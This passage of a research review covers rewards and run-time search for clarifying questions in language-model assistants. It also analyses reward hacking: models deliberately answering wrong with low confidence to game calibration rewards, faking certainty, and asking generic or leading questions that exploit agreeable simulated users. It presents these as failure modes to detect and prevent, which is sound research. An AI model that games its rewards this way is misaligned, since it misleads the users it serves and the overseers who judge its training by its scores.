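The same process could affect clarifying questions. If a model initially gives 2018 a 60% probability and is rewarded for being certain after the conversation, it could learn to answer "2018" confidently whatever the user says. Prism is the closest match among the methods for users, since it rewards confidence without a true goal to check it against.

Most clarification rewards differ from the mathematics experiments in two ways that lower the risk. First, a user's reply contains information the model did not have. A maths problem is complete from the start, so a certainty reward can only make the model more confident in its existing answer, whereas a clarifying policy can also raise its score by asking a better question. Second, an information bonus subtracts the model's certainty before the reply from its certainty afterward, so a model that is certain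 both before and after gains nothing.

The subtraction does create an incentive that certainty rewards lack, which is to appear uncertain at the start. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study a related problem in models that answer a question and state their confidence, c. One flawed scheme pays 1 + ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Consider a model with a 50% chance of being right:

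- honest attempt with c = 0.5: 0.5 × (1 − 0.69) + 0.5 × (−0.69) = −0.19
- deliberately wrong answer with c close to 0: about 0

Under some scoring schemes, a model can get more reward by answering wrong on purpose and reporting low confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such schemes sometimes learn to do this on realistic question sets. Other schemes discourage it by making the expected reward rise with the chance of being right. For instance, suppose a model that states confidence c receives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If its stated confidence equals its actual chance of being right, p, its average reward is p², so an attempt with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.25 on average.

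This shows that a model can learn to express low confidence when doing so is rewarded. It does not show that clarifying policies learn this, and the steady starting values in Deng and colleagues' run are evidence against it in that case. The risk is probably greatest for InfoPO's reward, which does not use a true goal and compares the policy's action with what it would do after a placeholder. The policy never has to complete a task from the placeholder text during training, so the outcome reward does not directly correct strange behaviour after the placeholder.

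### Protecting the scorer

Blocking gradients through the score has no drawback. Using the user's true goal as the target rules out most false certainty, but it requires somebody to know what each training user wants.

A frozen scorer also adds little overhead in many systems. CIGAsk already keeps a frozen reference model to stop the policy from drifting too far, and that model can also serve as the scorer. But a frozen scorer becomes outdated. As the policy gets better at using replies, it may benefit from details that the frozen copy cannot interpret, and questions about those details will receive too little reward. Updating the copy periodically is a compromise. Xie and colleagues do this for search agents, and Zhao and colleagues suggest it for larger training runs.

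Another option is to train a separate model as the scorer, as *PRInTS* (2025) does for search agents. It defines the information gain of a step as the change in the agent's chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, and estimates this chance by completing the task several times from each point. These labels depend on real successes instead of stated beliefs, but producing them takes a lot of compute. With eight attempts from each point, a ten-step conversation would need 88 completions, counting the starting point. In a clarification task, many of these would also need a simulated user. The trained scorer can also make errors, which a policy might learn to exploit.

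*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* has a language model judge in words how well each candidate intent fits the conversation, and uses the resulting scores as weights instead of log-probabilities. This should reduce the influence of typos and text length, though the judgement still comes from a language model.

The remaining defence is to keep an outcome reward, so that false certainty loses more than it gains. Liu and colleagues, whose agents keep notes on long documents, reward low entropy in the model's description of its progress, but limit how much that can earn:

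reward = α / (1 + e^H) + outcome reward

Here H is the entropy and α is the weight on the bonus. Since entropy is never negative, the first term cannot exceed α/2, however certain the model becomes. Across ten document lengths and two model sizes, training with this reward beat training on outcomes alone in 19 of 20 comparisons.

The anchor is weakest when every attempt in a group fails, because then only differences in certainty affect the update. Even with the anchor, Liu and colleagues' bonus for certainty about the final answer lowered accuracy.

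## Whether the rewards produce generic or leading questions

Even a reliable scorer can reward generic or leading questions. If users volunteer details whenever the policy says "Could you tell me more?", a generic question can earn as much reward as a precise one. If they agree with whatever the policy suggests, a leading question can look highly informative. Researchers have checked some of their trained models for generic questions. They have given leading questions much less attention, so the evidence on those comes mainly from calculation and from studies of how people and simulated users respond.

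### Which questions InfoPO rewarded

Kong and colleagues were concerned that InfoPO might encourage broad questions. A broad question can draw a long reply that considerably changes the policy's next action without supplying the missing fact. They therefore labelled two kinds of message. A *targeted clarification* asks for at least one item from a predefined list of facts the task needs, such as an order number or an email address, while a generic question asks for none. They did not use the labels in training.

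They then compared InfoPO with a version that lacked the gate, which gives the bonus less weight when the outcomes in a group differ.

| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted clarifications among the 10% of turns with the highest bonus | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean bonus for a targeted clarification | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean bonus for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
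| Correlation between response length and bonus | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Extra bonus for targeted clarifications at similar response lengths | +0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

With the gate, a targeted clarification earned on average 77% more reward than a generic question. Longer responses do not explain the difference, because it doubled when Kong and colleagues compared questions with responses of similar length. Without the gate, generic questions earned slightly more reward than targeted ones, and conversations were 30% longer.

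The gate only changes how strongly the bonus affects each update and is not part of the bonus formula. The higher bonus for generic questions must therefore come from something the policy learned, such as drawing longer replies or making its next message depend more on them. Either would fit the feedback loop that can arise when a policy scores its own questions. As with the task scores, a smaller fixed weight might have worked as well as the gate.

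The percentages in the first two rows are hard to interpret because Kong and colleagues do not report how often the policy asked each kind of question overall. If most of its messages were targeted clarifications, a 58.8% share among the best-rewarded turns would be unsurprising. The mean bonuses are better evidence. But the audit did not include the untrained model or one trained only on outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether InfoPO asks fewer generic questions than a model trained without the bonus.

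The labels also measure quality imperfectly. "How can I help you today?" counts as generic, yet at the start of a conversation it may prompt the user to state the whole request. Asking a customer for an order number counts as targeted even if the agent could have looked it up.

Repeating a question seems to earn little. Kong and colleagues classed repeated clarifications as meaningless actions, which as a group earned almost no bonus, but they did not report a separate figure for repeated clarifications.

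### When the simulated user is too helpful

In preliminary training runs by Deng and colleagues, the clarifier soon learned to ask vague questions repeatedly. These runs used the standard simulated user from τ-bench, which is instructed to reveal its information gradually. Whenever the clarifier asked whether the customer wanted to add anything, the simulated user disclosed the next part of its goal. Vague questions therefore earned high rewards, but the strategy did not generalize to harder situations where the clarifier needed a specific detail.

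Each vague question did make the customer's goal more predictable, so the likelihood gain was accurate and a better scorer would not have solved the problem. The problem was this particular user, who made it unnecessary to work out what was missing. The broad questions in the training data for Nous scored well for a similar reason.

Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter simulated user for training, which gives information only when asked a specific and relevant question. If the clarifier asks something vague, the simulated user replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the clarifier to be more specific. It replies "Who are you talking to?" if the clarifier outputs the placeholder text from its instructions instead of a question.

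The reply "No, that's all" is misleading when the customer still has unstated requirements, and a scorer that treats it as true may assign the true goal a lower probability than before. A vague question could then earn less than staying silent. This should discourage vague questions quickly, but it may also teach the clarifier not to ask whether there is anything else, a question that often does help real customers remember something.

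The tests used the standard, more helpful user, so the clarifier's improvement in task success did not depend on meeting the strict user again. However, Deng and colleagues describe the failure after training with the standard user without reporting how often the clarifier asked vague questions or how well the agent performed, so it is unknown how much the strict user contributed.

Li and colleagues built similar restrictions into CIGAsk. Their simulated user must keep each reply under 20 words, answer only the one point raised, and push back when a question is vague. If the policy asks which year the user means, it gets only the year. This removes the advantage of broad questions, but it also leaves the policy with no incentive to ask for two related details at once, even though a real user could easily answer "2019, federal."

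### Attempts to ask that contain no real question

CIGAsk also produced messages that looked like clarifications but gave the user nothing to answer. Li and colleagues identify two main failures:

- **Answering its own question.** The policy writes a question and a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. In the tax example, it might write "Which year do you mean? 2019."
- **Restating the request.** The policy makes a statement, such as "You want the operating loss carryforward amount", where it should have asked for the missing year.

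CIGAsk compares two versions that both contain the policy's own words, so the invented answer cannot earn an information bonus directly. The baseline in Deng and colleagues' method leaves out the question, so a lucky guess in the question could raise the score without any help from the user.

CIGAsk also subtracts 0.3 for a malformed clarification. The limits on the information gain keep the reward for a properly formed question between −0.15 and +0.6 before standardisation. The penalty for a question that misleads the scorer is therefore at most half the penalty for a malformed one.

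Removing the separate reward for asking about ambiguous requests roughly doubled the failure rate. That reward does not depend on the quality of the question, but without it the policy rarely asked anything, so most groups probably contained too few questions to compare using the information bonus. The policy may simply have had too little practice asking questions. Li and colleagues do not report the failure rates, so malformed questions could be either common or rare in the full version.

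### A leading question and a user who always agrees

A leading question can be well formed and name the right missing fact. Suppose the tax request has four equally likely meanings: the federal or state figure for 2018 or 2019. The policy asks, "You want the federal figure for 2018, don't you?" The user in this example agrees with any suggestion, so "yes" gives no information about which figure they want. The scorer still treats it as evidence and assigns 97% probability to the suggested meaning and 1% to each of the others.

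An entropy reward compares the 2 bits of uncertainty at the start with what remains:

entropy after the answer = −0.97 × log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 = 0.24 bits

The question therefore earns 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 bits every time, whichever figure the user wants. A likelihood reward depends on whether the suggestion was right, which happens one time in four:

average = ¼ × log₂(0.97 / 0.25) + ¾ × log₂(0.01 / 0.25) = ¼ × 1.96 − ¾ × 4.64 = −2.99 bits

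This is a heavy penalty, equal to 2.08 nats. But CIGAsk never lets a gain fall below −0.5 nats. A correct suggestion still earns its full 1.36 nats, which is under the upper limit of 2.0, so the average becomes

¼ × 1.36 + ¾ × (−0.5) = −0.04 nats

The table compares this with a direct question about which figure the user wants. After the user answers truthfully, the scorer assigns 97% probability to the true meaning.

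| Reward | Direct question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy | 1.76 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Change in next action | 1.76 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Likelihood gain | 1.36 nats | −2.08 nats |
| Likelihood gain with CIGAsk's limits | 1.36 nats | −0.04 nats |

The second row leaves out length normalisation. It assumes that the policy answers immediately with probabilities that match the scorer's belief, and that it would be equally likely to choose each of the four figures after the placeholder text.

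The entropy and action-change rewards cannot distinguish the two questions. The likelihood gain can, even with the limits, so a policy that tries both kinds should still learn to prefer the direct one. What the limits remove is almost all of the penalty for asking leading questions. With only two equally likely years, the average even becomes positive. If the scorer puts 97% on the suggested year and 3% on the other, a leading question earns

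½ × 0.66 + ½ × (−0.5) = +0.08 nats

CIGAsk's baseline can restore some of the penalty. Since the policy's question appears in both versions of the conversation, the suggestion may influence the scorer before the user replies. In the case with four meanings, suppose the wording alone raises the probability of the suggested meaning to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each. A correct suggestion then gains only 0.33 nats from the "yes", while a wrong one still loses 0.5, for an average of −0.29 nats. What the policy learns from CIGAsk would therefore depend partly on how much a suggestion shifts a real scorer.

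An outcome reward gives further protection, because a policy that relies on this user's agreement will give the wrong figure three times in four. This protection disappears when every attempt in a group makes the same false suggestion, because all the attempts then fail and only the information bonus can distinguish between them.

### Suggestions that deserve an answer

Suggesting an answer is not always a mistake. "You want the 2019 figure, is that right?" may be a sensible check if the conversation already points to 2019. Suggesting an answer is a problem mainly when a user who wants something else won't say so.

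Suppose again that there are four equally likely meanings. The policy suggests one of them, and users always say yes if it is right. The information in their answer then depends on how often they also say yes when it is wrong:

| Chance of agreeing with a wrong suggestion | Information in the answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 bits |
| 20% | 0.43 bits |
| 50% | 0.20 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

If the user always answers honestly, the suggestion is an ordinary yes/no question, slightly less informative than asking for the year. But if the user falsely agrees even one time in five, the answer loses almost half of its information.

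A confirmation can also be much more valuable than the amount of information it provides would suggest. If the policy is 95% sure what the user wants, a yes/no question that checks this gains at most 0.29 bits on average, by the policy's own estimate. But a 5% chance of buying the wrong ticket may easily justify one more question. For instance, the agent that bought a cabin upgrade too early needed the customer's confirmation, even though the price turned out to be acceptable.

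An information bonus does little to encourage such checks. Asking the customer to confirm the sneaker exchange earned slightly less reward than asking nothing. That is reasonable if the customer has already made clear what they want, but the reward doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The agent needs a separate rule, or an outcome reward that penalises acting without permission.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the trained model CIGAsk was given a trivia question about an American gangster and asked whether the user meant the one who was due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939. They describe this as a sensible clarification. It might be, but the question offers only one interpretation and invites a "yes". A question asking which year or prisoner the user had in mind would be easier to answer honestly.

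### Evidence on how readily users agree

None of the training studies described so far reports how often its model asks leading questions. InfoPO's audit has no label for them, and a leading question about an order number would count as a targeted clarification. The benchmark of Ta and colleagues would probably miss them too, because it matches each free-form question to the ambiguity it addresses, then produces a reply from the hidden intent. If a request could refer to a male or a female contestant, "Do you mean the man?" and "Do you mean the man or the woman?" would both count as questions about gender. The benchmark does penalise generic questions, because they address none of the listed ambiguities.

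Researchers could directly measure simulated users' tendency to agree by suggesting something other than what each user wants and counting how often the user says yes. This is possible because the training environment has a record of what each user wants. The result would show where a training setup falls in the table above.

There is reason to expect some false agreement from simulated users, because they are language models, and *Check My Work?* (2025) found that such models often defer to suggestions. In a simulated educational setting, the five models it tested became much less likely to give the right answer when a student mentioned a wrong one, mostly because they changed their answer to match the student's. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that simulated users inherit this agreeableness, and reports that they fail to reproduce how customers who lose interest become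 less willing to buy.

*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) includes a test interview in which the interviewee repeats the interviewer's suggestion as an answer. The system interviews people about AI at work and plans its questions by simulating how the conversation might continue. It asked a simulated legal professional how they used AI as a "stress test" for their own reasoning, and the simulated professional replied that they treated AI as a deliberate stress test for their own reasoning. The simulated professional's profile may have supported this answer, but an evaluator who read only the reply could easily mistake the interviewer's idea for the interviewee's.

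A simulated user in clarification training has a firmer basis for disagreeing because its instructions state its intent, but small models do not always follow those instructions. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous requests and found that a simulated user with 7 billion parameters answered consistently with its hidden intent on all eight, while one with 3 billion parameters did so on only one. The published examples show wrong answers to neutral questions, such as "Which period?", so they don't show the model agreeing with a false suggestion. But a simulated user that so often answers neutral questions wrongly is unlikely to reject false suggestions reliably.

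Survey researchers call real people's tendency to agree regardless of content *acquiescence*. The closest evidence from conversations with language models concerns what people accept after answering neutral questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to evaluate recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions, each with two reasonable options. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the assistant might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but propose a two-week timetable when the deadline was one week.

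| Recommendations accepted unchanged | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Containing an error | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ. Part of the higher acceptance may be justified, since their recommendations reflected the preferences they had just given, while the program chose at random when it had asked no questions.

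Comparing only the people who answered questions avoids this difficulty, because all their recommendations respected the preferences they had stated. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error concerned a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. They pointed out the error in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. Answering a question apparently made people treat the whole topic as settled. A user who answers a leading question with a false "yes" may therefore be less likely to notice the mistake in the final answer.

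## Searching for the best question at run time compared with training

The methods described so far change the model's weights. A program can instead leave the model unchanged and search for a good question during the conversation. The model proposes several questions and generates possible user answers to each, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The generated answers are based on the model's guesses about what the user wants, so the search doesn't require knowing the user's true intent. However, the program has to repeat this work for every question it asks.

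### One turn of a search

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a search of this kind. Suppose the program considers five questions, each with four possible answers, and ten possible intents:

1. The model lists ten intents that fit the conversation so far (1 call to the model).
2. The model writes five multiple-choice questions (1 call).
3. For each question and each intent, the model estimates how likely a user with that intent is to choose each answer (5 × 10 = 50 calls).
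4. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question from these probabilities (no calls).
5. The program asks the best question, adds the reply to the conversation and starts again.

One question therefore takes 52 calls, 50 of them in step 3, if a single call returns the probabilities of all four answers. If the program has to score the answers one at a time, step 3 takes 200 calls. In later turns, the program also checks the intents against earlier replies, which can add ten calls for each reply. Most of these calls are short and many can run at the same time, so the amount of computation grows faster than the delay.

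This search looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues questions that mainly help the program choose the next one. Looking two questions ahead would repeat the search for each of the 20 question-answer pairs, taking 52 + 20 × 52 = 1,092 calls in total.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop asking. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model asks only if the best question's value exceeds its cost, as described earlier. Estimating this value takes more calls when the outcome is a written answer. For each of the 20 combinations, the model would have to draft the answer it would give (one call) and score it against all ten intents (ten calls), which adds 20 × 11 = 220 calls.

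### How the search represents what the user might want

Choudhury and colleagues calculate the expected gain from the uncertainty in the answer:

expected gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the intent is known

This equals the average drop in the entropy of the intent, provided that all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. It is easier to estimate because a multiple-choice question has only a few answers, while a user could have any number of intents. Their illustration comes from a game of Twenty Questions about famous people:

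| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the last question is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict given the person's identity, so it reveals very little about who the person is.

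Earlier systems left out the second term. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) uses a fixed, finite list of possible intents and assumes that each intent determines the answer to every question. *Active Task Disambiguation* (Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with interpretations of the ambiguous task sampled from a language model. It treats these interpretations as equally likely and looks for a question that splits them evenly. Both systems in effect choose the question whose answer is most uncertain. This works when questions have clear answers, but a program trying to learn someone's taste in films might ask about their favourite ice cream simply because people's answers vary so much.

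Choudhury and colleagues compared several methods on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, without showing the questioner the lists. The table gives the average success rate across these three categories and six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| The model writes a question directly | 30.3% |
| The model reasons first, then writes a question | 39.5% |
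| Most even split of the sampled intents | 55.4% |
| BED-LLM | 70.7% |
| BED-LLM without the second entropy term | 57.6% |
| BED-LLM with entropy measured over intents | 42.2% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 38.6% |
| BED-LLM without filtering the sampled intents | 26.8% |

The even split represents the two earlier systems. Without the second entropy term, BED-LLM loses most of its advantage over the even split. The quality of the belief matters even more, since searching with the model's unfiltered guesses did worse than not searching.

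Those guesses are too narrow. When the researchers drew 200 guesses independently, most fell on a few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. The guesses also contradict earlier replies. After learning that the target was a man associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini proposed 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. BED-LLM asks for a varied list, removes the intents that conflict with earlier replies, and treats the rest as equally likely. But the same model checks the list, so it can wrongly remove the true intent. Equal probabilities also don't reflect that some intents are more common than others.

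The advantage was smaller in a test where the model asked simulated users about their taste in movies and then recommended ten films. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer did no better in this test than letting the model write a question directly.

Other shortcuts can also mislead a search. The kitchen robot of Ghose and colleagues estimates how each answer would change its belief, but assumes that all answers are equally likely. Suppose ten dishes are equally plausible, nine of them warm and one chilled. "Warm or chilled?" is really worth 0.47 bits. With equal weight on both answers, the estimate becomes

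log₂ 10 − ½ × log₂ 9 − ½ × 0 = 1.74 bits

This value is impossible for a question with two answers, which can provide at most 1 bit. It is also higher than the 1 bit provided by a question that splits the dishes five and five, so the robot would ask the worse question.

SAGE-Agent (Suri and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that use tools. It tracks its uncertainty about tool-call parameters and asks the question with the highest expected value of perfect information, the measure that Rao and Daumé used. Focusing on parameters keeps the belief small and close to what the agent has to do next. However, a user may want something that no parameter covers. In the earlier airline example, a booking tool might need a flight number and a cabin class but have no field for the customer's $600 limit.

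### Using search to create training data

*CLAIM* combines search with training. A search chooses questions for about 10,000 training examples, and a single model learns to imitate the search's choices.

The search applies CLAIM's measure of disagreement between language models to five models. An entropy of at least 0.45 nats in their answers suggests that the request is unclear. Another model judges directly whether the request is unclear, and if its verdict conflicts with the entropy result, a further judgement decides. This was necessary for 52% of the training requests. If the request is unclear, a model writes three questions and a simulated reply to each. The five models then answer again after each reply, and the program keeps the question that reduced the entropy most. The search takes up to 5 + 2 + 3 + 15 = 25 calls.

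The entropy estimates are coarse because five answers can produce only seven different values, and one answer that differs from the other four raises the entropy from zero to 0.50 nats. Each question also receives only one simulated reply, so a good question can lose to a worse one by chance.

Using five different models helps with the narrowness that Choudhury and colleagues found. On IN3, a test set of vague instructions, 88% of requests need clarification. Sampling one model repeatedly flagged only 34% of them as unclear, while taking one answer from each of the different models flagged 73%. On CLAMBER, another test set, the different models flagged too many requests, 61% when only 50% needed clarification.

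The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, first learns to imitate the search's decisions and questions. Group-relative training then rewards it for agreeing with the search's decisions and for the form and plausibility of its output, but never directly for information gain. The table shows how often a language model judge found that the questions were about the right missing detail.

| System | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
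|---|---|---|---|
| The search itself | 51.9% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Imitation, questions not selected by entropy | 43.1% | 50.5% | 45.0% |
| Imitation, questions selected by entropy | 55.2% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| The same, after group-relative training | 56.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

Selecting questions by entropy improved the imitating model by 12 to 21 percentage points. That model did slightly better than the search it learned from, possibly because random variation in individual simulated replies averages out over thousands of examples. Group-relative training then improved results slightly on two test sets but worsened them on IN3, which has only 108 requests.

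### Doing the search's work in advance

Deng and colleagues describe their training as *amortised* experimental design, meaning that the program does the search once, during training, and many later conversations benefit from that computation. Scoring the clarifier's eight alternatives at one point in a training conversation resembles one turn of a search. But each update also makes the better questions more probable, so the clarifier gradually learns to write such questions directly. At run time it needs only one call and doesn't have to generate hypothetical answers.

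Training requires a lot of computation up front. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* trained its question writer for 2,010 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight attempts at each prompt, for 257,280 attempts in total. If writing, answering and scoring a question each take one model call, that is about 770,000 calls, not counting the weight updates. A search that uses 52 calls per question would reach the same number after about 15,000 questions. The comparison is rough because the calls use models of different sizes, but it shows why training suits a busy service and search suits a task that comes up rarely.

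CLAIM's search uses about 5,700 tokens per training example, so creating the training data takes about as many tokens as running the search on 10,000 requests. After training, the model handles each request in one call.

Computing a slow uncertainty estimate less often does not always save time. PROUR, the system in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, normally estimates its uncertainty at every decision. When it did so at every second decision, its success rate fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, and the average task took 708 seconds instead of 697 because the agent needed more steps. When it did so at every fourth decision, the average task took 433 seconds, but the success rate fell to 23.0%.

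A run-time search is easier to adjust after deployment than a trained policy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, which asks a question only if the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the burden on the user. The burden depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, raising these limits increased the average number of clarifying questions from 1.9 to 5.6. When users could also correct a wrong answer, the average fell from 5.6 questions to 2.6, plus 1.3 corrections. A trained policy would probably need further training to adapt like this, unless its training had already covered different limits.

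### Known goals and new domains

Training on the likelihood gain requires the user's true goal, whereas a search averages over the model's own guesses and can't detect when they are wrong. In the earlier audit example, the scorer valued the question at 0.27 bits because its belief was mistaken, although the reply carried 0.74 bits. Training on the likelihood gain would have rewarded that question because the program has each training user's true goal.

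Information about other users' preferences can also help a search. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences without examples and 56.0% when its prompt described other users' preferences.

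A search needs no training, so it can be used with a new model or domain immediately. Choudhury and colleagues used the same method with six models. But a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. When GLM-4-32B replaced Qwen3-8B as both the agent and the source of PROUR's uncertainty estimates, the success rate averaged 33.3% with the old thresholds and 37.0% with new ones.

How well a trained model transfers depends on its training data. A model trained on IN3's training set correctly decided whether to ask in 89.8% of IN3 test cases, but in only 56.0% of CLAMBER cases. A model trained on CLAIM's broader data, without group-relative training, scored 85.2% on IN3 and 62.0% on CLAMBER. Deng and colleagues' clarifier transferred from retail to airline tasks, although both involve customer service and similar kinds of records.

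### How a search selects for errors

Searching at run time does not train the policy on the estimated scores, so errors in those scores cannot build up in the weights. But the search picks the question with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be overestimated. If every candidate is worth 0.5 bits and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the highest of five estimates will average 0.73 bits and the highest of 50 will average 0.95. This does no harm when all the questions are equally good, but when they differ, the same effect can put a poor question ahead of a good one. Considering more candidates therefore helps only if the estimates are accurate enough.

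Some errors are systematic. If the model simulates an honest user, it will estimate that a leading question about one of four equally likely meanings yields 0.81 bits, even if the real user agrees with every suggestion and so reveals nothing. The simulated user can also be overly helpful, like the one that misled Deng and colleagues' clarifier. If the program gives the simulated user a complete intent and lets it reply freely, that user may reveal the whole intent when asked "Could you tell me more?", which makes this question appear to be the best. Multiple-choice questions largely prevent this.

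Training can make such errors worse, because the policy learns to write more of the questions that the scorer overvalues. A search can only choose among questions that an unchanged model proposes, and designers can correct a faulty estimate without retraining. CLAIM lies between the two, because its model learns the search's mistakes along with its good choices, but the entropy score is not part of its reward, so training does not push the model to exploit that score further.

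### Direct comparisons

On ADAPT, REVOIR did clearly better than a trained policy. With examples in its prompt, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned with ReflectionDPO satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a model trained with STaR-GATE, the method of Andukuri and colleagues. Neither trained model was rewarded for each question's information gain, so these results don't show how search compares with that kind of training.

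The advantage was less clear on the ambiguous factual questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest and highest limits on how many words the user will read and write. Correctness is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | not reported |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
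| Fine-tuned with ReflectionDPO | 3.3 | 0.451 | not reported |
| Search by information gain, low limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | not reported |
| Search by information gain, high limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | not reported |
| REVOIR, low limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, high limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21,500 |

With low limits, REVOIR was about as accurate as the prompted model and asked half as many questions, but used four times as many tokens. The fine-tuned model did worse than answering immediately, so it doesn't represent training well. The search based on information gain asked the most questions but benefited little from them, as we would expect if it kept asking about details that didn't affect the answer.

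*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* provides the closest comparison with an information reward. It reimplements SAGE-Agent and Deng and colleagues' trained clarifier with the same 8-billion-parameter agent. It also includes Ask-before-Plan, an earlier system that decides what to clarify before the agent plans its actions.

| System | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task | Average on τ³-bench |
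|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Agent | 18.26% | 24.00% | 21.13% | 34.54 | 23.95% |
| Deng and colleagues | 21.70% | 24.00% | 22.85% | 23.55 | 24.27% |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.50 | 26.17% |

The trained clarifier scored 1.72 points higher than SAGE-Agent. The entire difference comes from the retail tasks, where the clarifier solved about four more of the 115 tasks per run. With so few tasks, each retail score has a standard error of up to about 4 points. The two systems solved the same share of airline tasks, and their τ³-bench scores differed by only 0.32 points. Ask-before-Plan did slightly better than both on average, although it doesn't use information gain for either search or training.

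SAGE-Agent asked fewer questions than the trained clarifier (1.9 per task, compared with 2.7), but its tasks took 11 more steps on average. These results favour the trained clarifier on efficiency but give very little evidence about which approach leads to more successful tasks. The two systems also differ in what they score and when they can ask questions. A fairer test would use the same model and the same measure of information gain for both approaches, with the measure used to choose among candidate questions at run time in one and as a training reward in the other.

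## Tests with impatient, uncertain and human users

Training and run-time search both rely on assumptions about how users reply. Most of the simulated users described so far know everything about their request and keep answering as long as the questions are sensible. Real users may lose patience or not know the answer.

### Users who stop answering

M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a description for an image generator. They started from detailed captions of photographs. A language model split each caption into separate details, a program hid between 1 and 15 of them, and a language model rewrote the rest as a request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, for example, but leaves out the horse and buggy on the sign. The simulated user knows the whole caption. At the end of the conversation, a judge model checks which hidden details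 appear in the assistant's description:

reward = number of hidden details recovered / number of details hidden

This is an outcome reward rather than an information bonus, so a fact counts only if it reaches the final description, but the reward is still closely related to the value of information. If the assistant makes good use of the replies, the values of its questions add up to the final recovery minus what it could have guessed from the request alone. That starting amount is the same for every conversation about a request, so rewarding the final recovery also rewards the total value of the questions. As in basic GRPO, every question in a conversation gets the same credit, but M R and colleagues reduced the resulting noise by sampling 32 conversations per request.

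The impatient version of the simulated user stops after a random number of answers, p. If the assistant may ask B questions, then

probability that p is at most b = (b / B)^1.5

With eight questions, this user answers 5.3 on average and has a 35% chance of stopping after four or fewer. The assistant is not told the limit. M R and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B with patient users and another with impatient ones, then tested both on 78 new photographs. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered. In the first three rows, the test set how many questions, if any, the assistant asked.

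| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Patient user, one question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Impatient user, one question per hidden detail | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Impatient user, assistant may stop early | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

The trained assistants kept most of their gain when users became impatient. The gain came from asking questions, since these assistants did little or no better than the untrained one when they could not ask any.

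Training with impatient users did not help, even in tests with impatient users. M R and colleagues had expected it to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. They did not measure the order of questions directly, but an assistant that had learned this should lose less when the user stops early. Recovery fell by 10.5 points for the assistant trained with impatient users, compared with 9.1 for the one trained with patient users.

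The reward may explain this result, because it counted every hidden detail equally. Suppose eight details are hidden and the user answers four questions, each revealing one detail. The assistant then gets a reward of 4/8 whether it has learned about the horse and buggy or about a tree in the background. The reward encouraged the assistant to uncover more details, but not to ask about the important ones first.

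Training also fixed the number of questions, so it never taught the assistants when to stop. When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they asked fewer than there were hidden details, and recovery was 7.2 to 13.3 points lower.

### The same assistant with people

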